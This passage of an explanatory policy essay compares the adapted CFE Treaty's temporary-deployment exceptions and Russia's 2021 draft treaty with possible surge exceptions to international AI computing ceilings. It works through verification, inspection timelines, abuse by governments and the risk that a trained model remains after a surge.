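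The statement also set out Russia's expectation that countries joining the treaty later, above all the Baltic states, would accept additional limits on the forces on their territory and on the possibility of "temporarily exceeding them". Russia was therefore trying to narrow the exception for new parties before it had taken effect for existing ones. By 2016 it had gone further, and Richter (2016), in *Reviving Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, lists the temporary margins above the territorial ceilings and the flank rules among the parts of the adapted treaty that Russia rejected most firmly.

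### The veto in Russia's 2021 draft

On 17 December 2021, with its forces massing near Ukraine, Russia published a draft treaty with NATO. Article 4 of the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Agreement on measures to ensure the security of The Russian Federation* (2021) would have returned deployments to their level on 27 May 1997, the day of the Founding Act. Russia and the states that belonged to NATO on that date could not deploy more forces or weaponry in any other European country than they had there then. They could make exceptions to eliminate a security threat, but only with the consent of all the parties.

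| | Adapted treaty (1999) | Russian draft (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit | A numerical ceiling for each territory | Foreign forces present on 27 May 1997 |
| What it covers | Tanks, ACVs and artillery | All military forces and weaponry |
| Consent needed for an excess | The host and the sender | Every party, including Russia |
| Largest excess | 459 tanks, 723 ACVs and 420 artillery pieces | No figure |
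| Role of other parties | To hear an explanation after the deployment begins | To approve or block it in advance |

The draft would have settled the argument about rotation because it does not distinguish between permanent and temporary forces. A brigade on a nine-month tour would have counted the same as a garrison. The draft would also have removed the need to define "substantial", because it allowed the older NATO members no additional troops in Poland or Lithuania.

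But the exception would have been useless against a Russian threat, the case that mattered most to those countries. Under the 1999 rule, if Poland feared a Russian attack, it could have accepted 459 allied tanks and explained why at a conference within about a week, whereas under the 2021 draft it would first have needed Russia's permission. The exception could have worked only for threats Russia also wanted to eliminate, such as terrorism. The Founding Act, whose date the draft used as its baseline, had expressly denied both sides such a veto.

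The restriction was also uneven. Read literally, it would have barred Germany, but not Poland, from sending a battalion to Lithuania, because Poland was not yet a NATO member in May 1997. Russia could have kept forces in countries where it already had them on that date, including Georgia and Moldova. Russia had proposed a similar baseline at the start of the adaptation talks, when it sought to ban foreign forces from countries that had none in November 1995.

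Another article of the draft would have banned exercises and other military activities above brigade level in a zone along the borders between the two sides. The brigade had also been the threshold for the basic allowance and in Richter's talks.

### From rotation to permanent brigades

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, NATO added battlegroups in Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Germany then abandoned the restraint it had defended in 2016, announcing in 2023 that it would permanently station a brigade in Lithuania. It formally established the brigade in 2025 and planned to have about 5,000 soldiers and civilian staff there by the end of 2027.

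The German brigade is hard to reconcile with the pledge as Germany once interpreted it. It is a combat force, additional to the forces of 1997, and openly permanent. Under the "around one brigade" standard, it would fill the region's whole allowance even without counting other allies' forces. NATO can still point to the pledge's condition about the security environment, and that argument became much stronger in 2022.

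The Founding Act sets no clear end to the pledge, and later events have not clearly ended it. The Act has no withdrawal clause, and Lozo (2026) writes in *Russia's history myths unmasked* that the Act might officially still be in effect.

Rotation has continued after the political reason for it disappeared. Before NATO's 2026 summit in Ankara, the Atlantic Council's *European allies can boost NATO unity at the Ankara summit* proposed stronger brigades in the east, with units serving for six months and headquarters for a year. It described permanent bases with families as unnecessary and undesirable. The supply of troops may now restrict deployments more than the pledge does. Ruiz Palmer and Simon (2026) write that NATO still struggles to generate and command forces at scale, while the United States is shifting its attention to the Western Hemisphere and the Indo-Pacific.

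Several experts have tried to design a limit that would also cover rotating units. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Reducing the Risks of Conventional Deterrence in Europe*, which Richter co-wrote, proposes limiting both permanent and temporary deployments in a zone on both sides of the border between NATO and Russia. In his own papers, Richter would allow forces to exceed the limits slightly for exercises or crises, under inspection rules modeled on the adapted treaty's. His 2016 version would keep the extra forces a minimum distance from the border. This would make a surprise attack harder, but in countries as small as the Baltic states it could keep reinforcements out of the areas they were supposed to defend.

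The American peace plan for Ukraine of November 2025 would have limited the country's armed forces to 600,000 people, according to Report.az's *Europeans propose changes to US Ukraine plan with higher army cap*. European governments responded with a limit of 800,000 that would apply only in peacetime. They also proposed that NATO not permanently station troops under its command in Ukraine in peacetime.

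The European wording has a simple emergency exception, under which both limits would lapse if war resumed. Unlike the 1999 allowances, the exception sets no maximum for the excess and requires no report or inspection. The wording also repeats the ambiguity of 1997, since "permanently" would leave room for rotating units. Euromaidan Press' *US and Europe draft security pact for Ukraine with 800,000-strong army* reported in December 2025 that a group of about 30 countries was planning a European force for western Ukraine, away from any ceasefire line. If those countries deployed the force outside NATO's command, the European limit on stationing would not apply to it.

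## Surge exceptions for limits on AI computing

Developers train the most capable AI models on large clusters of specialised chips, so governments and researchers have looked for ways to limit AI by limiting computing power. A compute ceiling would cap the AI computing capacity located in a country or region, or used from it. Like a ceiling on tanks, it would need to allow for emergencies. For example, a government fighting off a large cyberattack might want much more computing than its ceiling allowed for a few weeks. A surge exception would let it exceed the ceiling by a limited amount for a limited time.

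The CFE negotiators spent more than two years on an exception of this kind, but none of the main proposals for limiting AI computing uses the CFE Treaty as a model. They draw mostly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

### What a compute ceiling would count

The simplest ceiling would limit the number of AI chips installed in a country, but chips differ in speed, so the count needs a common unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures clusters in multiples of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on AI that far exceeds human ability. American export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which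 is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824.

A ceiling could also limit the electricity that AI data centres draw. Large centres are hard to hide, partly because they use so much power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with as few as 10,000 H100s. But chips do more work per watt with each generation, so a fixed limit on power would allow more computing every year.

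Counting the operations that chips perform comes closest to measuring the risk from training, because it accounts for both the size of a cluster and how long it runs. It is also the hardest measure to check, because an inspector can count chips in an afternoon but needs logs or continuous monitoring to know what the chips did last month.

The MIRI draft uses a limit on chips to support a limit on operations. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require governments to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s. By its estimate, 16 of these chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could not easily break the training limit.

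### Existing rules and proposals

The United States came closest to setting compute ceilings by country. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave countries allocations of total processing performance and counted exports of advanced chips against them. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, once BIS approved a company as a "validated end user", its later imports no longer counted against the host country's allocation. Some approved companies received their own allocation in that country instead.

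A country's allocation therefore limited only some of the chips in its territory. The exemption for approved companies had no fixed size and did not depend on an emergency, so it was closer to the CFE Treaty's exemption for peace operations than to its allowance for temporary deployments. BIS's explanation describes no temporary or emergency increase in a country's allocation.

In May 2025, when most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The allocations, like the adapted CFE Treaty, were written in detail but have almost no record of operation.

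The rule that rescinded them is based on who uses the chips. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is the capacity of about 758 H100s. Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days to get a licence, and a 30-day clause protects some shipments already on their way. These periods ease the transition to the new rule but would not help a customer that needed more computing in a later emergency.

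The MIRI draft would apply the same limits everywhere instead of giving each country its own. It contains three provisions that resemble a surge exception:

- An international technical body could authorise training runs above 10²⁴ operations for purposes such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The draft sets no maximum size or duration for these runs, but the United States and China could each veto them.
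- The head of that body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The draft seems to have tighter limits in mind, though the wording does not rule out looser ones.
- A government would normally have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. In an emergency it could move them first and report the transfer "as soon as practicable".

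Article VII of the adapted CFE Treaty let a state claim a fixed number of extra tanks on its own judgement, but these provisions would not let any state claim extra computing that way.

Scher and colleagues cite nuclear, chemical and naval treaties as precedents. Two other proposals draw on similar treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to certify national regulation and a ban on advanced chip imports by states that lack certification. The choice of models may partly explain why surge exceptions are missing, since neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to acquire forbidden weapons temporarily.

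In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of chip use that AI companies devote to making models more capable. Companies would log their chip use in hours, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Because the cap is a percentage, a company could increase the permitted amount by buying more chips. Neither of the proposal's two components, disclosure and reallocation, includes an emergency exception.

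Larsen and Dean see their cap as a way to buy time for a more durable arrangement, such as the one in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan makes computing visible to governments but gives them no procedures for making decisions. In reply, the project accepts that states would have to handle many matters case by case. For a surge, they would have to negotiate the size and terms of the exception during the crisis.

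### An illustrative surge of 42 days

Suppose a surge exception lets a country run 100,000 chips above its ceiling, a number chosen for illustration and not taken from any proposal. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

The surge lasts 42 days, the length at which a CFE exercise becomes a temporary deployment. In that time (3,628,800 seconds), the chips perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is about 145 times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run and about 36 times the computation that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025.

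The treaty could limit this surge by its peak capacity (100,000 extra chips) or by its total computation (1.5 × 10²⁶ operations). Only the limit on total computation would allow a country to run more than 100,000 extra chips for a shorter time.

| Surge | Total operations | Within a peak cap of 100,000 chips? | Within a total cap of 1.5 × 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips for 42 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
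| 100,000 chips for 84 days | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| 100,000 chips for 42 days at 60 percent utilisation | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| 50,000 chips for 84 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 200,000 chips for 21 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |

A peak cap, like the CFE allowances, sets no limit on duration. This would be a serious gap for computing, because a cluster that runs for a second month can do twice as much training, whereas a brigade does not grow by staying longer. The operator could also get 50 percent more computation from the same chips by raising utilisation from 40 to 60 percent, and an inspector counting chips would not detect the increase.

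A total cap closes that gap, but it doesn't limit how quickly the allowance is used. A million chips could use it all in about four days, before other governments had time to object.

A treaty would therefore probably need to cap both peak computing capacity and total computation. If verifying total computation proved too difficult, negotiators could combine a peak cap with a firm end date. In the example, 100,000 chips could perform at most 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 42 days. This limit is more than twice the expected total, but inspectors could enforce it by counting chips and making sure the operator switched them off on time.

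### The treaty's parts applied to a computing cluster

A fixed allowance of computation would become more useful each year, whereas the CFE allowances of 153 or 459 tanks could stay the same for years without changing much in military value. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by two-thirds every year. On that trend, after four years an allowance of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations could train a model that would have needed 81 times as many operations at the start, so the parties would have to keep reducing the allowance.

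A uniform allowance would also matter far more to some countries than to others. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. An allowance equal to 1 percent of the world total would add about 1.3 percent to American capacity, 7 percent to China's and 20 percent to the EU's.

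The CFE Treaty let any number of hosts use their allowances at the same time. This would be riskier with computing because data centres in different countries can work on one task over a network. The American rule of November 2026 deals with this problem by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers". A surge exception would need a similar rule. Otherwise, four neighbouring countries could use their separate allowances for a single training run.

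The CFE Treaty separated basic from exceptional deployments by size alone. For computing, how the chips are used matters at least as much as the number of them. Running an existing model for more customers is usually less dangerous than training a more capable one on the same hardware. A treaty could offer a small allowance for any lawful use and a larger one only for running existing models. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, at least with the methods of 2025. Governments could therefore require slow cables in any cluster that used the larger allowance, and inspectors could check the cables.

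**Host consent.** Requiring consent protects a host from unwanted foreign tanks. With a surge of computing, the host might welcome the business while other countries worry about the resulting model. The host's consent would still be useful, mainly because it would make one government answerable for the cluster. The home government of the company using the chips should probably have to consent as well.

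The MIRI draft would give outsiders much more power. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations, so the United States could block China from training a model to defend against American cyberattacks. Russia's 2021 draft would similarly have let Russia block deployments meant to defend Poland from Russia.

An ally can drive a brigade into Poland and out again, but a country is unlikely to build a large data centre for a six-week emergency. It would more likely switch on spare chips or take chips from other work. The time limit on a surge exception should therefore apply to how long the extra chips run, not how long they are in the country.

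Short breaks should not reset the limit on a surge, because a developer can save a partly trained model, stop for a day and then resume. Computation also accumulates across surges, whereas repeating a 42-day tank exercise all year only keeps the same force in place. If the cluster in the example repeated its surge for a year, the total would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

The CFE deadlines for notice, conference and inspection would be far too slow, because the cluster would pass the MIRI draft's training limit in about seven hours. The table shows how much computing it would have done by each stage of an exceptional deployment under the adapted treaty.

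| Stage under the CFE rules | Time since the surge began | Operations performed |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date to convene the conference | 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Latest date for fuller information | 21 days | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Earliest designated-area inspection | 26 days | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |

Governments would have to give notice of a training run before it began, because notice on the first day would be too late. The MIRI draft requires them to submit the code and data for larger runs in advance. A government under cyberattack could not wait for a long review, but it could start running an existing model while other governments examined its request to do anything more.

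The conference would have to meet within hours, probably online, and it would need the power to order a pause in the surge, which the CFE conference lacked. If delegates could only hear an explanation, the cluster would keep running during the meeting. The MIRI draft would let its technical body order a pause in a training run that showed worrying capabilities. A surge exception could use the same power without requiring every government's approval in advance.

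Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them. Scher and colleagues propose on-site inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. If these methods could not rule out prohibited use, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The draft is weaker on undeclared sites. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the United States and China had both agreed to the inspection. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Under the CFE rules, by contrast, a host that had reported an excess could not refuse a designated-area inspection.

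### A model remains after the surge

When a temporary deployment ends, the tanks leave and the neighbours face roughly the force they faced before. A developer that switches off every extra chip after a surge of training can still keep the model, copy it to other countries or publish it. Inspectors could watch the developer delete one copy but could not be sure that it was the only one.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as further training. Returning to the ceiling on day 43 would not remove a dangerous model finished on day 42.

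This is the strongest reason to limit a surge exception to running existing models. The limit would reduce the problem but not remove it. Developers can use a model's output to train its successor, and models can help with AI research, so an emergency surge could still leave behind better training data or new research results, which an inspector could not count. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much in this way. Larsen and Dean, writing in November 2026, count the running of models for capability research towards their cap.

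### Computing from abroad

A tank has to be near a border to threaten it, so the CFE Treaty could treat location as a fair guide to risk. But a company can use a data centre on another continent. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them. A ceiling on chips located in China would not have covered that computing.

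The adapted CFE Treaty counted a tank stationed abroad against both its owner's national ceiling and the host's territorial ceiling. A computing treaty could do the same. If a Chinese company rented 10,000 chips in Malaysia, they would count towards Malaysia's limit on chips in its territory and China's limit on computing used by its companies. A surge in Malaysia would then need room under both limits, or an exception to both.

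The second count would be much harder to verify. A tank belongs to one army, whereas a data centre may serve hundreds of customers and reallocate computing capacity among them every hour. A customer could also rent through a subsidiary. The American rule is meant to cover subsidiaries by using the location of the ultimate parent company's headquarters, but it applies only when the exporter knows how the data centre will use the chips.

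Operators could also move work between countries more easily than NATO could rotate brigades. If one country's 42 days ran out, a developer could send its saved model to another country and continue training there. The MIRI draft forbids owners from rotating small stocks of chips among sites to avoid monitoring. For a surge exception, it would be more important to keep counting a training run's days after it moved to another country.

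### Whether to allow an exception at all

Research on trade agreements supports including a surge exception. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models governments that set trade barriers repeatedly without knowing how much political pressure they will face in future. An escape clause lets a government under unusual pressure depart from its obligations temporarily if it accepts a penalty agreed beforehand. Rosendorff and Milner find that agreements with such a clause are more durable and easier to reach.

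Using the clause has to be burdensome enough that governments don't turn to it whenever a limit becomes inconvenient, but not so burdensome that a government in real difficulty would break the agreement or leave it. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) adds that each government knows how much pressure it is under, but the others do not. This complicates any emergency exception, but the burden helps here too, since a government that is exaggerating its emergency has less reason to accept it.

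By this standard the CFE exception put little burden on the host beyond reports and inspections. A computing treaty could demand more by requiring a country to offset its surge afterward. After the 42-day surge in the example, the country might have to stay 50,000 chips below its ceiling for 84 days. It would then gain no extra computation over the whole period, though it would have had the computation when it wanted it.

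Compensating later for a surge would suit ordinary use, but it would not undo a dangerous model. Rosendorff and Milner's theory concerns trade barriers, which a government can lower again when the pressure for them passes. Both sides lose some trade in the meantime, but the agreement continues. Scher and colleagues worry about a breach that could kill everyone, and write that it cannot be allowed to happen "even once". If they are right about the danger, no later penalty could make up for such a breach, and an exception that failed one time in ten would be a disaster.

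A government could also abuse an exception by declaring an emergency, starting a prohibited training run and finishing it while others were still debating the declaration. Governments would be most tempted to do this when they feared a rival was about to pull ahead, and several might declare emergencies at the same time.

But some governments might refuse to join a treaty without an exception, because in an emergency they would have to endure it or break the treaty openly. The MIRI draft lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it requires 12 months' notice, which is too long for a government with a six-week emergency. The state would also have to give up or disable its large clusters before it left, and other states could still attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues already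 acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

It would be better to treat running existing models and training new ones separately. A limited exception for running models, with prior notice, slow cables and repayment, could make a treaty easier to accept at a tolerable risk. The case against any exception is much stronger for training above the level that the parties consider dangerous, because one mistake could be permanent. That level would be difficult to choose because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. Negotiators could set the limit too high, and training within it could then lead to a catastrophe.
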